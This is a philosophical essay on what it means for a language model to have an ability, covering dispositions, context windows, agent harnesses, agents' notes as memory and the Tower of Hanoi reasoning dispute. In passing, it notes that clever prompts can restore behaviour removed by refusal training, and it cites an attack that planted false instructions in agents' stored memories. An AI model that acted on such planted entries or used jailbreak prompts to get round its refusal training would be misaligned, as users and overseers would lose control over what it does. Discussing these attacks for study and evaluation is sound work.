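Philosophers had replied to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's by suggesting that someone who makes mistakes in arithmetic may still be disposed to add correctly, but that something interferes. Handfield and Bird argued against this idea. They accept interference as an excuse when a sudden noise makes a man forget to carry a digit. But their character Saul also faces a mental sum with numbers too large for him to hold in his mind. A better memory might have let him solve it, but he doesn't have one, so he has no disposition to give the right answer. By the same reasoning, a model whose context window holds only 200 invoices has no disposition to find a duplicate among 400.

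Miller and Chomsky point out that people can know arithmetic and still fail at mental sums. Handfield and Bird can accept this, because knowing a rule may differ from being disposed to get the answers right. But anyone who defines competence as a capacity to succeed under suitable conditions is describing a disposition, and has to decide whether memory is one of those conditions or part of the thing that has the capacity.

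Sungho Choi also rejects internal finks. He contrasts dispositions with properties such as shape. A triangle that would turn into a rectangle as soon as someone began to count its corners is still a triangle, but he says a glass that would rearrange its own structure when struck is not fragile. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield builds on this contrast to distinguish dispositions from other properties.

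On the other side, Clarke describes a man who has the same muscles as people who are clearly strong, but something else within him would stop him from lifting heavy things. His muscles are a reason to call him strong. Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept internal ones, at least if typical dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic. Lewis's analysis also allows internal finks. He noticed that a glass could have one property that would make it break when struck and another that would remove the first before the glass broke, so that it was disposed both to break when struck and not to break.

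The examples support different answers. In Jim's case, the enzyme isn't hiding any remaining intolerance, because being tolerant consists in making the enzyme. Clarke's strong man, however, has muscles that would do the lifting if the obstacle were gone. So it matters whether we can identify a part of the thing that would perform the task without the obstacle. For a model with a short context window, that depends partly on how the model is built.

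Whether an ability is present also depends on which object we are describing. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with boron rods hanging above it and a fail-safe mechanism that drops the rods into the pile when radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down. So are the uranium and the raised rods together, although the mechanism would remove that disposition in time. The whole assembly, including the mechanism, is not disposed to melt down. These claims can all be true because they are about different objects. Similarly, a model may be able to find the duplicate even though the agent made up of the model and its harness cannot.

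### Where does a model end?

Unlike a glass, a language model has no obvious boundary. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. This function takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token that might come next. On their account, the software that cuts text into tokens, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, the prompts, the filters and the tools are background conditions, not parts of the model.

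Harding and Sharadin admit that this is largely a convention, which they chose because it fits what testers do. To the extent that evaluations of a model all hold a feature fixed, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model. Testers often vary the prompt and the sampling procedure, so these don't count. When the surrounding software becomes very elaborate, for example by chaining together many calls to a model, Harding and Sharadin think it is appropriate to call the result a new model.

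By this rule, the harness that deletes invoices is outside the model, but the length of the context window is inside it, because most such functions accept only lists of tokens up to a fixed maximum. Awkwardly, the rule lets a model's boundary move when the model hasn't changed. If every tester used the same harness, the harness would count as part of the model until somebody tried another. That is tolerable in a convention, as long as nobody treats the boundary as a discovery about the model. On this view, people who disagree about whether retained reasoning belongs to Astra are disagreeing about which way of drawing the boundary is more useful.

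### Why success under some conditions is not enough

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any account of what a model can do. They illustrate these requirements with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

An ability has to involve reliable success. Kevin might guess right about one vase. A program that picked every token at random could, with enough luck, produce any text a language model has ever written, but it is able to do almost nothing. Anthony Kenny made the same point about a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life.

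An account also has to separate competence from performance, since Kevin doesn't lose his eye for porcelain when the light is bad. Harding and Sharadin mention research by Mirchandani and colleagues in which a different way of cutting the input into tokens significantly improved language models' results on the first ARC test, a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. Cutting text into tokens also explains why models had trouble counting the *r*s in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare this to a limit of perception and conclude that the failure shows little about the model's cognitive capacities.

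These two requirements suggest a definition: a model is able to do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe most people in machine learning already use this definition. The invoice model meets it because it succeeds 95% of the time in a harness that keeps its history.

Harding and Sharadin reject this definition because it fails their remaining requirement, that success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might sort a collection correctly because he has memorised the label of every piece. Or he might be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. He is reliable under those conditions, but he cannot detect forgeries. Language models do similar things. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts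 such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

### When does a model count as trying?

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition to the definition. A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing the task. For short, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", but they don't mean that it has a will or intentions, and they leave open whether models are agents.

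They propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when, and only when, the tester changes something that matters to the task. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the tester can replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and then rephrase the original question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", which should not. If the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the model was not trying to add. A model can also pass the test and get the sum wrong, in which case it tried and failed.

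To evaluate a model, the tester writes many questions and gives them to the model under several sets of background conditions. She discards every output that does not count as an attempt, using a procedure fixed in advance. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few attempts remain.

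That caution matters for the invoices. Once the harness has deleted the first half of the invoices, changing one of them doesn't affect the model's answer. A tester who checks this should conclude that the model was not trying to find a duplicate among all 400 and should discard the run, though most people would say that it tried and failed because it had lost half the evidence. This oddity doesn't change the final verdict, because the model does well in a harness that keeps the history. But anyone who discarded all such runs and published the success rate for the rest would make a very bad harness look good.

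Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits of the test. It cannot separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in every situation. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has no harmless change to make. In such cases researchers may have to examine what the model computes internally.

The distinction between failing and not trying is most useful for models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. This training mostly makes a model less likely to try, and a clever prompt can often bring the behaviour back, which suggests that the model never lost the ability. A filter that blocks a model's harmful output is a mask in the strict sense, because the model keeps the general ability but lacks it as deployed. Training that worked perfectly would be a harder case, because a model that could never try would be like Lehrer's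 imagined sweet-hater. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the definition could then also require some suitable action to be practically available to the model, as measured by the probability the model gives it.

### The verdicts on the invoices

The definitions disagree about the invoice model, and they disagree in a different pattern when the obstacle is the model's own window:

| What having the ability requires | The harness deletes half the invoices | The model's window holds only half of them |
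|---|---|---|
| It would succeed if it got the task | No | No |
| It would succeed if it got the task and kept its causal basis | No, unless the task is redescribed to include a full history | No |
| It would succeed in a suitable proportion of cases | Depends on the harnesses considered | Depends on the harnesses considered |
| It is disposed to succeed when it tries | General ability yes, specific ability no | Disputed, because the mask is internal |
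| It succeeds reliably under some conditions | Yes | Yes, if a harness can work around the window |
| It succeeds reliably under some conditions when it tries | Yes | Yes, if a harness can work around the window without giving the answer away |

When the harness causes the failure, the model lacks the ability only under definitions that consider nothing beyond the present circumstances, and the packed glass is a good reason to reject those. The more plausible definitions allow that the model has a general ability. They disagree when the context window causes the failure, and the definitions in the last two rows attribute abilities very readily in that case. For example, a harness could divide the invoices into four batches of 100 and show the model every pair of batches in turn. Each of the six runs would fit in the window, and any two matching invoices would appear together in at least one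 of them. Does the model then have the ability to find a duplicate among 400 invoices, or does the ability belong to whoever thought of the batches?

### A prompt that contains the answer

The phrase "some conditions" is broad enough to include rigged ones. A prompt might contain the answer, and the model would succeed by repeating it. To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin rely on the requirement that the model be trying to do the task. Suppose the prompt is "What is 23 + 34? Hint: 57." If the tester changes 23 to 24 and leaves the hint alone, a model that merely copies the hint will still answer 57, and the error will reveal the copying.

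But the hint can change with the question. Harding and Sharadin count any procedure for turning a question into an input as a prompting strategy, so the procedure could do the sum and write the result into the prompt. When the tester changes 23 to 24, the hint changes to 58. The copied answer then changes just as a calculated one would, and the model passes the test without doing any addition. To detect this, the tester has to supply a false hint. Yet Harding and Sharadin also tell testers to use only the kinds of input that the model will meet in deployment, which rules out false hints if the hints in deployment are always correct.

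They could answer that the model really can give correct sums in that deployment, just as Kevin could earn his living at an auction house that sold only vases he had memorised. That is fair as a claim about specific ability, but it does not support the general claim that the model can add, which needs the false hint. They acknowledge that excluding rigged conditions takes some work and is harder for testers when developers keep their training data secret.

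The invoice harness that keeps the full history passes this stricter check. If we change one of the two matching invoices so that they no longer match, the model should stop naming that supplier. If the harness had instead added a note naming the guilty supplier, the model would probably keep repeating the name.

The six-run harness is more troublesome because it passes every version of the test. It supplies a plan but no answers, and the model's output depends on the invoices in the right way. If the conditions may include any plan a person could devise, a model that reliably carries out small steps will count as able to do every task that someone knows how to break into such steps. Harding and Sharadin could say that a harness this elaborate creates a new model, but they don't say how elaborate it has to be. One way to restrict the conditions is to let them give back to the model only what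 it has already received or produced. They could then include restoring the deleted invoices but not adding the supplier's name. The six batches would count in the model's favour only if the model had thought of them itself.

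## Does a short context window hide an ability or limit it?

The definitions of ability conflict when a model's own window holds only 200 of the 400 invoices. The verdict should depend on why the model failed, because people say a model "ran out of context" when software deleted part of its text, when the text was longer than its training had prepared it for, and when it had the whole text and still got the answer wrong.

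### How a context window works

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It scores the current token and every earlier token by comparing the current token's query with each token's key. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses the weights to blend the tokens' values into an updated representation of the current token. The network repeats this in each of its layers.

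*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that attention can reach only the token positions inside the context window. Text outside the window therefore has no effect on the output. If invoice 37 is no longer in the window and nothing still there mentions it, the model computes exactly what it would have computed if the invoice had never existed.

Context windows are finite partly because attention takes a lot of computation. It compares tokens in pairs, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons each time a layer applies attention, and a text of 200,000 needs about 20 billion. Some newer designs reduce the work by skipping most of the pairs.

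The other reason is that the model is trained only on texts of certain lengths. Attention by itself carries little information about word order, so the model also receives a signal for each token's position. It may accept a text longer than those in its training data but handle it badly. Engineers can rescale the position signal so that long texts look more like the training texts, and YaRN is a popular way to do this. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, credit such methods, together with more efficient forms of attention, for windows that now reach a million tokens in models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

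### Deleted text and unpractised lengths

In the simplest case, the harness deletes text that the model could have used, as the Standard harness did with Astra's private reasoning. Deleting the text hides an ability rather than limiting it.

A model is harder to judge when engineers could lengthen its window but it has never been trained at the greater length. It usually needs more training to do well at that length, and training changes the weights. In Miller and Chomsky's comparison, such a model looks like M*, the device that improves only when somebody redesigns it.

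Yet the training may teach little about the task. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on puzzles from BABILong, a test that scatters the facts needed for simple deductions through long documents. No training example exceeded 9,216 tokens, but the method improved reasoning over much longer texts, in tests of up to 128,000 tokens. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026) compared two ways of training a model for long texts, using the same starting weights, data and number of tokens. One gave more weight to predictions that depend on distant text, and its gains were concentrated in cases where the text was long and the evidence was far from the question.

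So the untrained model had much of what the long task requires, but lacked the skill of applying it across a long context. I would not say that it could already do the long task, since no change in its circumstances would have been enough. But it would also be wrong to conclude from tests at the long length alone that it can't make the deductions. A claim of competence has to include the length of the problem as well as the kind.

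### When the text is all there

A model can also fail when everything it needs is inside its advertised window. Its effective context is the part of the window over which it still works accurately. Qin and colleagues cite RULER, a 2024 benchmark on which most models' effective context rarely exceeded half the advertised length. Other estimates are lower, and all of them depend on the task and how much loss of accuracy the tester tolerates.

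In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the model and the problem fixed and changed only the length of the input. They took short problems that models mostly get right and put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the facts and the question. To check that the models could still find the facts and the question, they asked them in a separate run to recite both word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2%.

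In one of the researchers' examples, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After they inserted 25,000 spaces, the model copied out the problem correctly and calculated that x2 was 100. Its output then gave no value for x3, with the explanation that the value of x2 was missing.

Because essays might distract a model, Du and colleagues next used spaces as filler, and accuracy still dropped. They then masked the filler so that attention skipped it. The model had the same readable text as in the short version, but with a larger gap between position numbers. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty fell from 97% with no gap to 47% with a gap of 30,000. Masked tokens receive no attention weight, so the filler cannot have drawn attention away from the facts. Du and colleagues connect the drop to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards certain positions.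 If that is right, the failure has much the same origin as that of a model never trained at a given length, and the advertised window is longer than the length the model can handle reliably.

Larger models did better. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got all of these sums right at every length. A Claude model fell 67.6 points to 14.6% on the multiple-choice questions. Blind guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is different from no longer knowing them.

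As a partial remedy, the researchers had Mistral-7B, another small model, copy out the relevant facts and then answer from the copy in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt contained only text that the model had received or produced, so the researchers did not give it the answer, although the procedure was their idea rather than the model's.

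These models are old now, and newer ones seem to lose less. Qin and colleagues put 6,550 questions about real documents, 32,000 to 256,000 tokens long, to four models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wanted to know what makes a long text hard apart from its length, and they measured three properties:

- *Scope* is the share of the text that contains evidence for the answer, *S*/*L*, where *S* is the number of evidence tokens and *L* the length of the text.
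- *Dispersion* is (*H* − *S*)/(*L* − *S*), where *H* is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last.
- *Reasoning depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before.

In the invoice task, the two matching invoices make up about 0.5% of the text. Dispersion is 0 if they are next to each other and 1 if they are the first and last in the pile.

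Within a given kind of task, scores were 1.66 points lower at the 75th percentile of length than at the 25th. The corresponding gaps were 2.14 points for scope, 1.60 for depth and 1.10 for dispersion. The gap for length was 2.01 points when the evidence was scattered and 1.13 when it wasn't. Qin and colleagues describe a sharp fall in the first case and relative stability in the second, which is strong wording for a difference of 0.88 points. Their longer texts also had different questions, so the study can't show that length caused the lower scores.

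*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from the prompt and apply it, found a much steeper decline. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it was over 32,000. But the longer contexts also contained more to learn. Extra reasoning effort helped more models at the longer lengths, which suggests that some of the loss came from how much computing the models used rather than from what they were able to do.

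### The same text, handled five ways

If a model does badly on a text that fits in its window, a different way of handling the text may help. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same long inputs directly and through four harnesses, which let a model search the text, read parts of it or call itself on smaller pieces. In one task, which resembles the invoices, the model gets 700 memos containing 2,500 statements and has to name the 15 that contradict facts established elsewhere in the pile. A partly correct list gets no credit.

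GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of these memo problems when it read everything in one go. It solved all of them at half the cost with mini-swe-agent, a harness that gives the model files and a command line, but 10% with OpenCode, another harness of this kind. Averaged over four tasks, Sol's score rose from 60% without a harness to 68% with its best one, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5%.

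Qwen's weights had not changed, so its score of zero was a poor measure of what it could do. This evidence is better than that from the six batches of invoices, because the harness supplied general tools and the model decided how to use them. But a command line provides exact search and stored tables, which do work that the model would otherwise have to do through attention. A model that finds contradictions by writing a program has not shown that it could find them by reading.

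A harness meant to extend a model's memory can also hide an ability. Sol identified every pair of equivalent programs in 44% of cases when it read them directly, but in 0% of cases with the OpenCode harness. A tester who had tried only OpenCode would have reported that Sol lacked the ability.

### Kripke's objection

All these experiments treat "it would succeed with more memory" as a testable claim. Saul Kripke argued that the corresponding claim about people has no clear basis. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he asks what fact about a person makes it true that she means addition by "+". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the puzzle (*Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022), she has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition for smaller numbers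 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both meanings.

She is disposed to answer 125 when someone asks for 68 + 57, but this doesn't show that she means addition rather than quaddition. Some numbers are too long for anybody to take in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for her to handle, and her dispositions then fit both functions.

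The defender of dispositions will want to say that a person would give the right sum if she had enough memory and lived long enough. Kripke asks how anyone could know this. *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws* (Kowalenko, 2008) quotes him: "Surely such speculation should be left to science fiction writers and futurologists." A brain stuffed with extra matter might add, or it might do something else.

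Kripke also has a deeper objection, which *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski and Jones, 2012) develops. There are many ways to enlarge a memory. A version of this person with an unlimited carbon brain might add, while one with an unlimited silicon brain might quadd. If we choose the first version because it adds, we have assumed what her dispositions were supposed to establish. However, *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* (Guardo, 2012) points out that Kripke asserts, but never proves, that nobody can describe the ideal conditions without mentioning right answers.

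### Fodor's reply

Jerry Fodor saw nothing wrong with the claim that people with unbounded memory would, other things being equal, be able to add any two numbers. Physicists routinely make similar idealisations when they explain the behaviour of gases by assuming that molecules collide with perfect elasticity, which would require a world without electrical forces. Nobody knows what such a world would be like, but that doesn't undermine the gas laws. In Fodor's view, we need to know only the consequence that the claim about memory states, not everything else that would follow from having an enormous brain.

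Martin Kusch replied that the gas law's idealisation is justified in ways that Fodor's is not. The gas law belongs to an established theory, experiments can approach the ideal conditions, and physicists can put back the forces they left out and get better predictions. Kowalenko thinks these demands are too strict for science in general. An idealisation may be meant to isolate one component of a system, even if that component never acts alone. He cites evidence that arithmetical understanding and working memory are separate parts of the mind, so it makes sense to ask what arithmetical understanding would do without the limits of working memory.

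Podlaskowski and Jones offer a way to do that without imagining a giant brain. Instead of idealising the person by giving her a property she lacks, such as infinite memory, we can abstract by leaving her memory out of the description, as astronomers leave out the temperature of the planets when they calculate orbits. Since there is only one way to ignore memory, we no longer have to choose among giant brains. But this works only if memory really is irrelevant to the competence in question, which they leave to empirical research. Memory is plausibly irrelevant to addition, but holding on to what one has read looks like a large part of finding a duplicate in a pile of invoices.

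### Experiments that Kripke could not run

People routinely enlarge a language model's context window and retest abilities such as addition, which nobody can do with a person's memory. The results partly support both the view that a short window hides an ability and the view that it limits it.

Fodor's kind of claim can now meet Kusch's own standards. A tester can give a model increasing amounts of its history, see whether the score approaches the level the claim predicts, then remove the history and see whether the score falls. The claim that Astra would have worked out the puzzle games' rules if it had kept its reasoning turned out to be true, at least for the amounts of memory those games need.

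Kripke's doubt applies to at least one real model. Llama-3.1-8B added three numbers correctly 97% of the time, so anyone would have predicted that it could also add them with a gap in the middle of its prompt. With a large enough gap, it was wrong more often than right, although the sums and the readable text were the same. It was not quadding, since its errors followed no rule that anybody has identified. Still, as the sceptic argued, its accuracy at short lengths did not guarantee accuracy at longer ones. GPT-4o had nearly the same short-range score, but for it the prediction would have been correct up to the longest gap tested. The difference between the two models could only be found by running the experiment.

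Choosing among enlargements is now also a practical problem. An engineer can rescale a model's position signal, train the model further, give it a searchable file or have it recite the facts first. Pham and colleagues got 10%, 44% and 100% from the same model on the same memos. A claim about what a model could do "with more memory" has no single truth value if the phrase can mean any of these, and choosing whichever version succeeds is the circular procedure that Kripke criticized. Evaluators can avoid both problems by specifying the enlargement before the test.

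Experiments also cannot show that a model works at every context length, because any finite set of tests leaves longer ones untested. A model that works perfectly at a million tokens might fail at two million. This should worry us less than it worried Kripke, who wanted to know what fixes the meaning of a symbol over an infinite range. People who ask what an AI system can do usually care about a finite range of tasks, and they can test most of it.

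### What a transformer could compute in principle

Another approach uses mathematics rather than experiments to work out what a transformer could do with an unlimited context window. The answers depend on whether the transformer is allowed to write out intermediate steps.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential operations before producing each token, however long its input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results limit a transformer that must answer immediately to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve if their size may grow moderately with the input. The class includes adding and multiplying long numbers, but most theorists believe it excludes many problems in which each step needs the previous step's result.

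Writing out steps removes this barrier, because every token the model writes becomes part of its next input. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The usual proof constructs a transformer that writes down the machine's current state and what it has put on the tape, then reads that record back to work out the next step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how much power the model gains from a given number of steps. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input length, such as *n*² or *n*³, their model solves exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*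 (2026).

The context window serves as memory in these results. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that fixed-size transformers with a window of length *s*(*n*), where *n* is the length of the input, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve using *s*(*n*) cells of tape. The window has to grow with the memory a problem needs, but not with the time it takes. So a short window does limit a model that works alone, even with unlimited time.

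How much memory a task needs depends on what the model can go back to. If it can reread any of the 400 invoices, it needs room for only two at a time and a note of how far it has got. Comparing all 79,800 pairs this way is slow but takes very little memory. If the model sees each invoice only once, it has to keep a record of all 400. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) describes theoretical work that makes the same point about agents in general: an agent's computing power depends on the outside memory and context management that engineers attach to its fixed model.

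The theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that every model with a notepad has every competence. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), many of the proofs construct a transformer to simulate a given machine. They don't show that training would find those weights, and Llama's trouble with a gap in its prompt suggests that a trained model can be far from the ideal one.

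Even if a trained model could simulate any Turing machine, this would show less than it seems to, because somebody would have to supply the right program. A patient clerk with unlimited paper, who can follow simple rules without error, is universal in the same sense. He could work out anyone's tax bill from a sufficiently detailed rulebook, but nobody would call him competent in tax law. *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski, 2012) discusses a reply to Kripke that faces the same worry, since it traces what a person means to her dispositions to complete simple tasks. Adding single digits and carrying may well be all there is to adding long numbers, but someone who can carry out those steps may still lack the plan, as with the six batches of invoices. Competent agents differ in that they have the method or can find it.

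### Otto's notebook

If a model is allowed to reread stored text, does that text count as its memory? Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked the equivalent question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her.

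"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but not every book on a person's shelf. The notebook is constantly in his life, he can consult it easily, and he trusts what he finds there without further checking. The paper also suggests, less confidently, that an entry must be there because he consciously accepted it at some point in the past.

Agents' notes meet these conditions to different degrees. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote its own notes and received them on every turn, so they meet the conditions well. A large archive that the model has to search meets them less well, because the search may miss the relevant entry. A summary made by compaction is always present and the model relies on it, but it may omit something the model had accepted, such as the warning about the customer records, just as Otto might fail to copy an address into his new notebook.

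Strangers can also write in an agent's stored notes, a problem Otto hardly had. Xu, Dai and Zhang, whose paper I discuss below, cite an attack that planted false instructions in agents' memories with a 98.2% success rate, and the instructions persisted across sessions. An agent that trusts such an entry satisfies the first three conditions. Only the last explains why we shouldn't treat the entry as something the agent had learned.

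### Notes and learning

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, reject the comparison with memory altogether. A system can change its behaviour either by changing its weights or by changing the text in its context window. Most agents that "remember" do only the second. They save text, search it later and paste the results into the prompt, but their weights never change. Xu and colleagues compare this to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and can use it only when she consults the diary, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it everywhere.

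They support this with a theorem about combining ideas. Suppose a field has *k* concepts, which make *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and a task asks for the result of combining two of them. An agent gets the *n* solved pairs it has stored right, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs is at most *a*, however good the examples it retrieves. Its overall accuracy is then at most *n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*)*a*. To reach a target accuracy *t* above *a*, it needs at least *N*(*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) stored examples. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and an agent that gets 60% of new pairs right needs about 3,700 stored examples to reach 90%. For a learner that changes its weights, the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the combining rule is and may be far smaller.

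The theorem's weak point is *a*, which may reach the target if the model can work out the rule from a few examples or if a note states the rule outright. In that case, the theorem implies no disadvantage. Xu and colleagues accept this and acknowledge that they have not tested the effect on a leading model with equal computing budgets. So the theorem shows that a pile of examples can be a poor substitute for learning, but it leaves open the possibility that notes are sometimes memory.

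Their remaining point is that the acquired skill depends on the notes and is lost without them. Clark and Chalmers would not find this a strong objection, since Inga also loses access to the address when she is asleep or drunk. But the dependence does affect what one can infer. A lesson stored in the weights may be available in a session where nobody thought to retrieve it, whereas a lesson stored only in notes requires someone to supply the right ones.

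I think the two papers answer different questions. Clark and Chalmers give sensible conditions for saying that an *agent*, including its store of notes, remembers something. Xu and colleagues give the right test of whether a *model* has learned something, which is to withhold the notes. Suppose the coding agent's harness keeps the warning about the customer records in a file and inserts it into the model's context at every step. The agent then remembers the warning all afternoon by any standard its employer cares about, even though the model has learned nothing about customer records.

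## When a long task fails, is the method missing or only the execution?

An agent with everything it needs in view can still fail at a long task, because one mistake in a thousand steps may spoil the result. In 2025 researchers argued publicly about such failures in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a very short method produces a very long solution.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must bring the stack to the third peg by moving one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

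Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, meaning that the chance of an error is the same at every move whatever came before. Its chance of a flawless solution is then *p* raised to the power of the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
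| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has learned the method by any ordinary standard. It would still fail the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly two times in three. To have an even chance of solving the puzzle with 20 disks, it could average only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

### Apple's puzzles

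In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't reason at length, and also scored OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and, in the main comparisons, up to 64,000 tokens.

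On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they started writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

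The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Scores did not improve, and performance still collapsed at about the same problem size. Shojaee and colleagues found this striking because discovering a solution should take far more computation than following one. They concluded that the models have limited ability to follow logical steps. But the result is also evidence that a missing method did not cause the failures, since supplying it made no difference.

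### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. A full solution needs about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, and the first version of the Apple paper had gone beyond 12. Lawsen also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. There is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the models still got zero for not solving those puzzles.

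Shojaee and colleagues removed both sets of puzzles from their revised paper and kept their conclusion. Keeping it was reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, because most models failed before nine disks, well within the token limit. Lawsen concedes this but suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. In one replication, a model stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

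A limit on output length explains lists that are correct but unfinished, but it doesn't explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so with ten. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for the solution in stages, so that no single reply had to be long. The model still had trouble at around eight disks.

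Lawsen's better evidence comes from asking several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could recite one without understanding it. A more informative test would start from a scrambled position, because a model would have less to recite.

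Both sides now accept that most models stopped giving complete, correct solutions to the Tower of Hanoi well before they reached the token limit, but they disagree about why. Lawsen thinks the models understood the method and chose not to write out long lists, so tests should distinguish "reasoning from typing". Shojaee and colleagues consider careful execution part of reasoning, and compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a maths exam. Writing out a thousand moves takes much less than discovering the method, but it certainly takes more than typing, because the model has no board in front of it and must work out from its own list where every disk is.

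### Was the collapse just compounding?

A sudden fall to zero can come from independent errors as well as from a breakdown. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, the score that a constant error rate of about 0.67% per move would give. Nine disks take twice as many moves, so the same error rate would give a score of only 3.3%. A model with that error rate would have a 43% chance of failing all of 25 attempts at nine disks.

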